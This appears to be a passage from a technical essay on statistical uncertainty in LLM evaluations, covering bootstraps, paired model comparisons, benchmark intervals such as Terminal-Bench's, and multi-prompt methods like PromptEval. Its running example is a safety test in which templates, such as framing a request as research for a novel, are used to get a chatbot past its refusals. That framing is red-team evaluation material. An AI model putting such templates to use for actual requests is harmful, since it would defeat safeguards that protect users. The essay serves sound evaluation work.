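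The number of clusters probably explains most of the disagreement. Indeed's simulations had 100 to 400 inputs. With 20 clusters, a cluster bootstrap understates the variance, and the hierarchical bootstrap's double counting happens to offset this. But the amount of double counting depends on how noisy the lower levels are, so there's no reason to expect it to be right in general. Anglin also got good coverage from a more principled fix, a formula that uses the equivalent number of independent observations and widens the interval when there are few people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. A test with 200 requests is large enough for the cluster bootstrap if unsafe answers aren't confined to a few requests.

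Leaving out the top level is a much worse error than resampling too many levels. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated a test of AI agents that operate mobile apps. The agent repeatedly attempts several tasks in each app under different configurations, such as different stored data or colour themes. Resampling only the repeated attempts gave 95% intervals with 17% coverage. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and resampling tasks too raised it to 95%.

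Their full method is a hierarchical bootstrap, yet its coverage did not exceed the nominal level. This is probably because they based the simulation on real results where, in most configurations, agents either always succeeded or always failed, so there was little noise between attempts for the bootstrap to count twice.

### When every request uses the same templates

Writing 1,000 separate phrasings takes a long time. The evaluator could instead write 5 templates, such as one that presents the request as research for a novel, and insert all 200 requests into each. This still gives 1,000 prompts, but the design is now crossed.

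Some templates will get past the chatbot's refusals more often than others, whatever the request. Suppose that 0.0004 of the wording variance is common to a template in this way and the other 0.0056 is specific to a combination of template and request. A variance of 0.0004 is a standard deviation of 2 points, so the failure rate might be 4% with one template and 8% with another. The test has only five of these template effects to average over:

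Var(mean) = 0.0140/200 + 0.0004/5 + 0.0056/1000 + 0.0364/4000 = 0.0001647

The standard error rises to 1.28 points. The template effect accounts for less than 1% of the variance of a single score but almost half the variance of the mean.

A bootstrap over requests still gives about 0.92 points, because every resample contains the same five templates. That is fine if the evaluator cares only about these five, for example because a product always wraps users' requests in one of them. D'Oro and colleagues similarly leave their 15 apps out of the resampling because they regard the apps as a curated set, not a random sample. If the templates stand for all the ways users might phrase a request, 0.92 is too small.

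The crossed design also changes how to allocate the sampling budget. Doubling the requests to 400 would reduce the standard error only to 1.11 points, and even unlimited requests would leave it at 0.89. Using 20 templates with one answer each would reduce it to 1.00 with the same 4,000 answers.

The obvious remedy is to resample the templates too. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) analyses a method that does this. For the refusal test, it goes like this:

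1. Make a table with a row for each request and a column for each template, and put the average of the four answers in each cell.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, with replacement.
3. Separately draw 5 columns, with replacement.
4. Average the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet, counting a cell again each time its row and column come up together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take the standard deviation of the averages.

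The result is only approximately right. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, warned that different ways of resampling such a table can lead to very different conclusions, some of them misleading. As Owen explains, McCullagh also proved that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for a crossed design, even for the plain average of a complete table. Two approximations worked reasonably well in McCullagh's analysis, resampling rows and columns separately and simulating new data from a fitted statistical model with row and column effects. Owen prefers resampling because such models are hard to fit to large tables with many gaps, and he shows that resampling still works when there are gaps and when some rows or columns are more variable than others.

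The approximation tends to overstate uncertainty for large tables. Noise specific to one cell affects the row averages, the column averages and the cell itself, so the pigeonhole bootstrap counts it about three times. This matters little when row and column effects dominate. For the 200-by-5 table, Owen's full formula gives an average of 1.31 points, close to the true 1.28. His simpler formula for large tables would give 1.49, but it doesn't apply with only five columns. Drawing the 1,000 cells as if they were independent would give about 0.54 points.

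Five templates are still too few for a reliable estimate. If template effects follow a normal distribution, chance differences among the five templates would put the reported standard error between about 1.1 and 1.6 points in about four tests in five, and outside that range in the rest. Writing more templates would help more than running more resamples.

Owen's example shows how much the method can matter when there are many rows and columns. Netflix customers had given about 100 million film ratings, with an average of 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. If that many ratings were independent, even a tiny gap would look significant. But ratings of the same film tend to be similar, and a typical rating shares its film with about 56,000 others, so an ordinary bootstrap would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of roughly 56,000. Owen resampled customers and films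 separately and found that the Sunday-Tuesday gap was still about eight times its standard deviation, so he concluded that it was real.

Owen and Eckles later extended the pigeonhole bootstrap to designs with more than two crossed factors in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), so an evaluator who also had several judges grade every answer could resample requests, templates and judges separately. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples for averages and many other, more complicated statistics.

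### The mean and the spread across requests

The evaluator can produce two metric distributions from the 4,000 answers in the nested design. The 10,000 averages from the cluster bootstrap describe uncertainty about the mean failure rate and have a standard deviation of 0.92 points. The distribution of failure rates across requests has a standard deviation of 11.8 points and shows whether a few requests account for most of the failures.

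Plotting the 200 observed rates would exaggerate the spread across requests, because each rate is a noisy estimate from only 20 answers. The observed rates have a variance of 0.0170, while the true rates have a variance of 0.0140.

The *beta-binomial* model is a standard way of removing this noise. It assumes that each request's true failure rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that the number of unsafe answers is then like the number of heads from a coin with that bias. If V is the variance of the true rates and each request gets m answers, the model implies

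observed variance = V + (μ(1 − μ) − V) / m

which the evaluator can solve for V:

V = (m × observed variance − μ(1 − μ)) / (m − 1)

With 20 answers per request, an observed variance of 0.01702 and μ(1 − μ) = 0.0564, V is 0.0149. This removes only some of the excess, because the model treats the 20 answers to a request as independent given the request's rate, while in this test they come in groups of four with the same wording.

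The evaluator can use a single answer from each wording. Each of a request's five answers then comes from a different wording, so the model's assumption holds. The observed variance would be larger, about 0.0225, because each rate comes from only five answers, and the formula gives V = (5 × 0.0225 − 0.0564) / 4 = 0.0140. To avoid discarding three-quarters of the data, the evaluator can instead add a second beta distribution to the model to describe how the wordings' failure rates vary around their request's rate.

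A beta distribution with a mean of 0.06 and a variance of 0.0140 has parameters of about 0.18 and 2.85. It is very lopsided:

| Failure rate | Share of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1% | 55% |
| Above 10% | 18% |
| Above 32% | 5% |
| Above 50% | 1.7% |

Using the uncorrected variance of 0.0170 would put 2.4% of requests above a failure rate of 50%, which is about 40% too many.

The test has only 200 requests, so this curve is uncertain too. The evaluator uses the cluster bootstrap again to draw a band around it. For each resample of 200 requests, they re-estimate the mean and variance components, fit a new beta distribution and plot its curve. One resample might have a mean of 5% and a variance of 0.010, which would put 0.9% of requests above a failure rate of 50%. Another might have a mean of 7% and a variance of 0.018, which would put 2.5% above it. This is the two-loop procedure from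 environmental risk analysis, with resampled requests in the outer loop. More requests would narrow the band but would not reduce the spread of the curve inside it.

Under the fitted beta distribution, only about 8% of requests have a failure rate inside the 4.2% to 7.8% interval for the mean. That figure and the shares in the table depend on the choice of a beta distribution, and Ferson's objection to convenient distributions applies to that choice. Suppose instead that about 80% of requests never fail and the other 20% each fail 29% of the time. The mean is still 6% and the variance is still 0.0140, but no request fails more than half the time. The beta distribution predicts that three or four of the 200 requests would fail that often, which is so few that the test data would help little in deciding which description is right.

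## Question noise and answer noise on public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are shared sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare their models. Researchers have run some of them often enough to separate answer noise from *question noise*, the uncertainty that comes from testing one set of questions instead of another equally good set. For single models on one coding benchmark, question noise was much larger than answer noise, as in the refusal test. But for the gap between two models' scores, answer noise is usually larger, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so question noise partly cancels out.

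### Error bars for one model

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller of Anthropic sets out the basic method that later work builds on. He assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. The score then estimates the model's skill at questions of that kind, and its standard error includes both question noise and answer noise.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks whose questions come in groups:

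| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Correcting the standard error for this grouping hardly changes it for RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, but triples it for DROP.

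Miller also recommends collecting several answers to each question and averaging them. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the question component of the variance is 1/12 and the answer component is 1/6. In that case, two answers per question reduce the variance of the mean by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If the model answers immediately, for example with the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator can instead use the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter as the score. This removes answer noise completely, but it doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

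Miller advises against lowering a model's *temperature* to reduce answer noise, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Take a true-or-false test on which the chance of a correct answer again varies evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the answer noise but triples the question component of the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, so the evaluator has gained no precision and can no longer reduce the variance by averaging repeated answers. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances had ranged evenly from a third to 100%, the mean would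 have risen from 67% to 75%.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A benchmark score means little until someone compares it with another model's score. If the two models answer separate samples of questions, the variances of their scores add up. If they answer the same questions, the evaluator can do a *paired comparison*, which takes the difference between the two scores on each question and averages the differences. With N independent questions and scores A and B on each,

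Var(mean difference) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / N

Cov(A, B) is the covariance, which is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. The models generate their answers independently, so the randomness in one model's answers is unrelated to the randomness in the other's, and all of the covariance comes from their expected scores on the questions. Pairing therefore reduces only question noise, while averaging several answers to each question reduces only answer noise.

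Suppose two models each get about half of 500 questions right. For each model, the question component is 0.15 and the answer component is 0.10. The correlation between the models' expected scores is 0.9, so their covariance is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135.

| Comparison | Answers to each question | Question part | Answer part | Standard error of the gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
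| Unpaired | 10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Paired | 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| Paired | 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Without pairing, most of the variance comes from the questions, so ten times as many answers reduce the standard error by only about a fifth. Pairing makes the answers the main source of variance, and the same increase then halves the standard error.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta does a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy:

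| Comparison | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing alone requires no extra data when the evaluator already has both models' scores on every question, but developers often publish only the totals. Miller suggests that they also publish the correlation between the models' scores, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error from each model's own standard error.

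With one answer per question there is an even simpler version. Let W be the number of questions that only the first model got right and L the number that only the second got right. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong contribute nothing to the gap. The gap divided by its standard error is roughly

(W − L) / √(W + L)

If W is 70 and L is 50 on a 500-question benchmark, the gap is four points and the ratio is 20/√120, or 1.8, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Wang shows that this ratio gives practically the same answer as a bootstrap over questions that keeps each question's two scores together, and as the sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split the W + L questions at least as unevenly.

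The gaps in the HumanEval table are the smallest *observed* gaps that would count as significant. A true gap of exactly that size, 1.96 standard errors, would be missed about half the time. To be detected reliably (80% of the time), a true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In one of Miller's examples, reliably detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, even with no answer noise. In another, with only 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

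### Measurements on more than 100,000 pairs of models

Miller's examples use assumed variances, whereas Wang measured them from millions of scored answers, comparing every pair of models on each benchmark. For each pair, he calculated the variance of the question-by-question differences in score. Where models had answered each question several times, he split this variance into a question component and an answer component. He then plotted the standard errors against accuracy, leaving out pairs in which one model was obviously better.

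For most benchmarks, the total noise is easy to predict, because the paired variance with one answer per question is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. The hypothetical pair above has a paired variance of 0.23, close to the predicted 0.25. The standard error of a gap is therefore about √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of questions. For two models near 50% on a 500-question benchmark, that is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about four points could easily be chance.

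A leaderboard has room for one error bar per model, but the standard error of a paired comparison depends on both models, and could in principle be much smaller for two very similar models than for two very different ones. Wang's plots show that on most benchmarks the standard errors vary little enough between pairs that a single figure at each level of accuracy is a reasonable guide.

Wang also found that paired answer noise is usually greater than paired question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. Question noise was only about a sixth of answer noise for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between the two runs. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard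 errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged the scores over five successive checkpoints.

Temperature changes the balance between answer noise and question noise, as Miller warned. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. An evaluator who lowered the temperature to get a cleaner comparison would only have reduced the share of the noise that averaging over repeated answers can remove.

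An exception occurs when models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, where the noise is closer to that of two unrelated models. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the findings may not carry over to safety tests. He also did not apply Miller's correction for grouped questions. Averaging many answers to each question can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and another has a 61% chance, enough answers will show that they differ. But on true-or-false questions, a user who takes the majority of many answers gets nearly every question right with either model.

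### Why single scores look different

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much less benefit from repetition. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%, and for any model's score by at most 23%.

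The results of Zhou and colleagues seem to conflict with Wang's mostly because the two studies estimated different quantities. Zhou and colleagues estimated the accuracy of one model, so differences in difficulty between problems do not cancel. Wang estimated the gap between two models, which removes the difficulty common to both. Temperature probably explains some of the remaining conflict, since Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models, while Wang's finding is strongest at the more usual settings of 0.7 to 1.

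Even with paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking. They recommend running each problem two or three times, mainly to estimate the variance components, and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

### Why the spread of a few totals is a poor guide

Evaluators often measure noise by running the whole benchmark K times and taking the standard deviation of the K total scores. This leaves out question noise and measures answer noise poorly. Wang shows the second problem with a simulation of five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer.

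The true standard deviation of a run's total is 5 points, but five totals are too few to estimate it precisely. In 95% of such experiments, the estimate would fall between about 1.7 and 8.3 points. An evaluator who got an estimate near the low end could conclude that the benchmark is about three times as precise as it is.

The evaluator can get a much better estimate from the same data by averaging the sample variances of the individual questions, as in the refusal test, then dividing by 100 and taking the square root. The result would almost always be between 4.8 and 5.2 points. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but Wang found that the variance estimate from the five totals was about 500 times as variable as the one from the individual questions. Adding the questions together before measuring the spread discards the information that each question provides separately.

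The better method assumes that chance affects each question independently. This is true of the random draws that generate answers, but not of the random seed used to train a model, which can make the model better or worse at many questions at once. Measuring the seed's full effect requires comparing totals from separately trained models.

The evaluator also has to subtract leftover answer noise from the question component, as in the refusal test. This correction matters especially for paired comparisons, where that component is small. Without it, Wang's estimates of the paired question component from five answers to each MATH500 problem were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

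### Two kinds of accuracy

How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator cares about a model's performance on the benchmark's own questions or on questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two estimands. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its expected score on all the questions that might have gone into the benchmark. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, tests several methods on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

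The same average is usually the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the intervals differ. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it allows for a different set of questions on each test, while the benchmark's questions are fixed. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication.

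Zhou and colleagues show that, with five runs on each of 99 problems, the right interval for new problems was about four times as wide as the right interval for the same 99 problems. An evaluator who treated the 495 results as independent would get an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

Pairing matters only for generalized accuracy. When the questions are fixed, their difficulty adds no uncertainty to either score, so pairing has nothing to cancel, and the variance of the gap is the sum of the two models' answer-noise variances.

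Keller and colleagues also fit a generalized linear mixed model to estimate each AI model's generalized accuracy. In a typical version of this method, the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly rises with the model's ability and falls with the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve.

In NIST's tests, the mixed model gave similar estimates to simple averaging but with narrower intervals. Those intervals depend on extra assumptions and may be wrong if the model describes the data badly, for example because the questions' real difficulties form two separate clumps. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and NIST claims the gain in precision only for models that fit properly.

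The method also reveals differences that average scores don't show. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, while the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, but the models answered each one more consistently. More runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which would benefit more from new questions.

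### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Readers could mistake one kind of accuracy for the other in the results of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark tests AI agents (models that carry out a job in many steps) on 89 command-line tasks, and each agent tries each task at least five times. The published intervals reflect only the variation between tries at the same tasks, so they describe benchmark accuracy.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models. The models ran under six *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools and keep it working through a task. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of models that are adjacent in the ranking. When Messing treated the tasks as a sample and allowed for differences in how well each model works with each harness, the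 intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

A rough calculation shows why the change is so large. It assumes that an agent succeeds on 80% of tries and that 65% of the variance of a single result lies between tasks. With five tries at each of 89 tasks, the standard error is 1.1 points for the agent's success rate on those tasks and 3.6 points for its success rate on similar tasks in general. The later Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard gives margins of 1.1 to 1.7 points, about the size that variation between repeated tries alone would produce.

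Messing's result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because two intervals can overlap even when the gap between the scores is significant, especially if the models attempted the same tasks. His intervals also include uncertainty about which harness will be used, which is irrelevant to a buyer who has already chosen one. But a direct test of the gaps gives a similar result. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reports a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks and corrects for the number of comparisons. The test found no significant difference in 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring agents.

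Neighbouring agents are the hardest to separate, though. Among all 325 pairs of agents, the same bootstrap failed to separate only 23%. The post goes too far in calling those pairs statistically equivalent, since 89 tasks may be too few to reveal a real difference. The leaderboard distinguishes strong agents from weak ones well, but it ranks agents with similar scores poorly.

### Intervals that count only repeated runs

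Other developers and benchmark builders use intervals like Terminal-Bench's. Messing lists MLE-bench and PaperBench, which report the standard error across repeated runs, and the testing company Vals.ai. OpenAI also resamples attempts at each problem to compute the intervals in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It acknowledged in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 that this method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". SWE-bench and Tau-bench give no intervals.

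Wang calls Terminal-Bench's intervals incorrect, but there is a good argument for them. The task authors chose the 89 tasks because they seemed difficult, realistic and possible to check automatically, rather than drawing them at random from a list of all command-line work. Resampling the tasks therefore produces an interval for a population that nobody has defined. Because that interval looks rigorous, it may mislead readers more than a narrow interval with a clear meaning. An interval for the fixed tasks shows how much the score would change if someone ran the same agent again. It also allows agents to be compared fairly, since they all attempt the same tasks.

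Zhou and colleagues accept part of this argument. The problems they used were the most recent on LeetCode at the time, so they call the wider population an idealisation and report both kinds of interval. Wang also accepts that answer noise is enough when only the particular questions matter. His examples are a driving test with published questions and a set of important unsolved problems in mathematics.

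But few readers care about these 89 tasks for their own sake. A company choosing an agent wants to know how well the agent will do the company's own work, and a narrow interval can lead the company to treat a two-point gap as evidence about that. Such predictions deserve less trust when the population of tasks isn't well defined, yet leaving out the variation between tasks makes them look more reliable.

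The set of tasks isn't really fixed either. *Benchmarks as Software* reports an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed since the benchmark was built. Repairing the defects for version 2.1 raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points, many times the published margins. The ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. These results support using the benchmark to rank agents, but not putting much weight on a particular score.

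Later versions have changed the tasks again. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, including two because all the latest models solved them on every try. Removing such tasks lowers those models' average scores, although the models are no less capable. The maintainers now require new runs after any such change, so an interval for benchmark accuracy applies to only one version.

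Repeated runs also don't measure the effect of anything held fixed between them, including the harness. Claude Opus 4.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged over 15 points across four harnesses, according to the LessWrong post. *How good is your harness?* uses a statistical model to separate the harness's effect from the language model's, and concludes that picking the best harness improves scores about as much as picking the best language model. Some harnesses also suit some models better than others, so testing every model in the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

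Part of the harness effect may come from time limits. On version 2.1, switching an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but *Benchmarks as Software* reports that allowing more time for each task closed the gap, because the slower harness had been running out of time. Memory limits also affect scores. When Anthropic gave agents five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten tries at each, scores rose by 1.54 points, and the effect of extra resources on Terminal-Bench was larger. Ten tries with only the usual memory would not have revealed this effect.

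## PromptEval: a distribution of scores across prompt wordings

Most benchmarks also use one fixed prompt template, so every question appears with the same instruction, labels, line breaks and punctuation. PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates a model's score under each of a hundred or more templates, using about as many evaluations as it takes to test two to four of them.

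### The case for many prompts

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues drew attention to the problem by giving open models prompts that contained a few solved examples and varying only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Maia Polo and colleagues recount that accuracy on the same task could differ by up to 76 percentage points between formats, and that a format that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues proposed that evaluators report the *performance spread*, the gap between a model's best and worst scores. The spread is easy to understand, but it can only grow as the evaluator tries more formats, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same set of formats.

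In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the ranking of models often changed with the template. They called for evaluating models with many prompts and reporting summaries such as the average score over templates. The main obstacle was that testing 100 templates takes 100 times as many answers as testing one.

More recent models are still sensitive to wording, though rarely by 76 points. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in eight benchmarks in ways that should not affect the correct answer. They added typos, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted extra context such as a persona, and had a language model paraphrase the questions. In their checks, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original wording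 to the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the effect of a typical alteration, because each is the worst of its group. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Rerunning the same prompt can also swap two models with similar scores, and Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of those changes might have happened without the alteration.

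They also report that prompt changes account for about half the variance in most of the open models' results, and over a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper bounds, because with one run per prompt any random variation in the answers is counted as an effect of wording. They also describe the variance of single answers, which is a poor guide to how much the benchmark score would move. Suppose a model gets each of 500 questions right under half of all wordings, with a different half for each question. All the variance then comes from wording, yet the model scores about 50% under every wording, give or take two points, because the changes on individual questions mostly cancel.

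Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did repeat their prompts. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted them:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
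| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

Most of the remaining variance in originality came from models responding differently to the same prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first when told it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th with other prompts.

The 36% comes mainly from prompts that asked for something different, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas. Giving more original answers to such a prompt is following instructions, not sensitivity to wording. Four of the ten prompts made only minor changes to the basic request, with new phrasing, a formatting rule, a different order or spelling mistakes, and they scored about the same as the original.

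The newest models in these two studies date from late 2025, so neither shows whether the models released since then are steadier.

### Filling in a grid of templates and questions

Suppose an evaluator has 100 templates for one subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and that the subject has 250 questions. The full grid of templates and questions has 25,000 cells. PromptEval can work with about 500 answers, as many as it takes to test two templates on every question:

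1. Choose the cells to test. Pick a template at random from those with the fewest answers so far, then pair it with a new question from those with the fewest answers. Continue until each template has 5 questions and each question has 2 templates.
2. Fit a statistical model to the 500 results.
3. For each template, add up the correct answers on the 5 questions tested and the predicted probabilities of a correct answer on the other 245, then divide by 250. This is the template's estimated score.
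4. Sort the 100 estimated scores to get the distribution and its quantiles.

Averaging each template's five results would not work. If the model gets 70% of questions right with every template, an average of five results has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the 100 averages would spread over most of the range from 0 to 100% even though the templates are equally good.

The statistical model in step 2 reduces this noise by sharing information across the grid. In its simplest form, the *Rasch model* from educational testing, the probability of a correct answer is

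P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

where θ measures how well the template works and β how difficult the question is. NIST's mixed models have much the same form, with AI models in place of templates. With θ = 1, a template has a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. Because other templates' results help to reveal which questions are hard, three correct answers out of five count for more on hard questions than on easy ones.

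This simple version has to estimate 350 values, one for each template and one for each question, from 500 answers. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried calculating θ from features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks, or from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They described each template with 25 numbers, so the method estimates 25 weights instead of 100 separate values of θ, and similar templates get similar scores. Fitting the model takes a few seconds on a laptop.

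### The consistency result and the test on MMLU

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that PromptEval is *consistent*. As the numbers of templates and questions grow, the estimated quantiles converge on the quantiles that the full grid would give. There are two errors to control. One is the error in the fitted values of θ and β, which the proof assumes goes to zero. The other is the chance difference between the predicted and actual scores on untested questions. For a single template it shrinks quickly as the number m of untested questions grows, but the proof needs it to be small for all I templates at once. The probability that it exceeds ε for any of them is at most

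2 × I × exp(−2mε²)

which goes to zero unless the number of templates grows exponentially with the number of untested questions.

The result depends heavily on the statistical model being right, and in particular on each template shifting the log-odds of success by the same amount on every question. If a template's quotation marks cause trouble only in grammar questions, the predictions for that template can be wrong however much data the evaluator collects. The result also requires the fitted values to converge, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. Convergence follows from standard theory when the number of fitted values stays fixed, but in the experiments every question had its own β, so the number grew with the benchmark.

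For MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 100 templates on roughly 14,000 questions, which produced about 21 million answers. They then hid most of the results and tried to recover the distribution for each subject from 200 to 1,600 answers. Even the simple Rasch version was much more accurate than averaging, and the versions that used template features were usually better still. Most versions estimated the median accurately from 200 answers, but the 5% and 95% quantiles usually required more, which makes sense because a few unusual templates determine them and, in the example above, the statistical model predicts 98% of each template's results. The advantage over averaging was also smaller with only 20 templates.

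The full grid also shows that models' overall MMLU scores varied little between templates, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, however, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. The best template varied by subject, so much of this gap disappeared in the overall average.

### What the quantiles tell a user

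Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such skill might get. These can favour different models, as with two imaginary chatbots:

| | 5% quantile | Median | Best template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| Chatbot B | 74% | 77% | 79% |

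A company that writes its own template and can test many templates should prefer chatbot A. A company whose customers type their own requests may prefer chatbot B, which does nearly as well on average and much better with an unlucky wording.

Chatbot A's 5% quantile means that five of the 100 templates score 60% or less, averaged over all the questions. It does not mean that 5% of users get a score that low, unless users' wordings are distributed like the templates. It also does not measure the success rate on the hardest questions, which can be far below 60% even with the best template.

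The best-template score is useful only to someone who can find that template and keep using it. It is also biased upwards if the evaluator picks the template and reports its score on the same questions. Suppose 100 templates are equally good, but answer noise gives each score on 250 questions a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 5 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using some questions to choose the template and the rest to score it. Answer noise also widens the whole distribution, as it did with the observed failure rates in the refusal test.

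### Estimating moments or variance components instead

PromptEval needs a list of templates in advance. ReliableEval, another multi-prompt evaluation method, uses the *method of moments*, which estimates the mean and variance of a distribution from the mean and variance of a random sample. An evaluator can apply this method to wordings drawn from a generator instead of a fixed list, as long as they remove answer noise from the variance, as in the refusal test. They can also use the variance to choose how many wordings to sample. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across wordings, 9 wordings give a standard error of 1 point for the mean.

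However, a mean and a variance do not determine the quantiles. With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the 5% quantile is about 75% if the scores follow a normal distribution. If instead nine wordings in ten score 81% and the tenth scores 71%, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the 5% quantile is 71%. The method of moments is enough for an average over wordings, but a user concerned about bad wordings needs either the distribution itself or an assumption about its shape.

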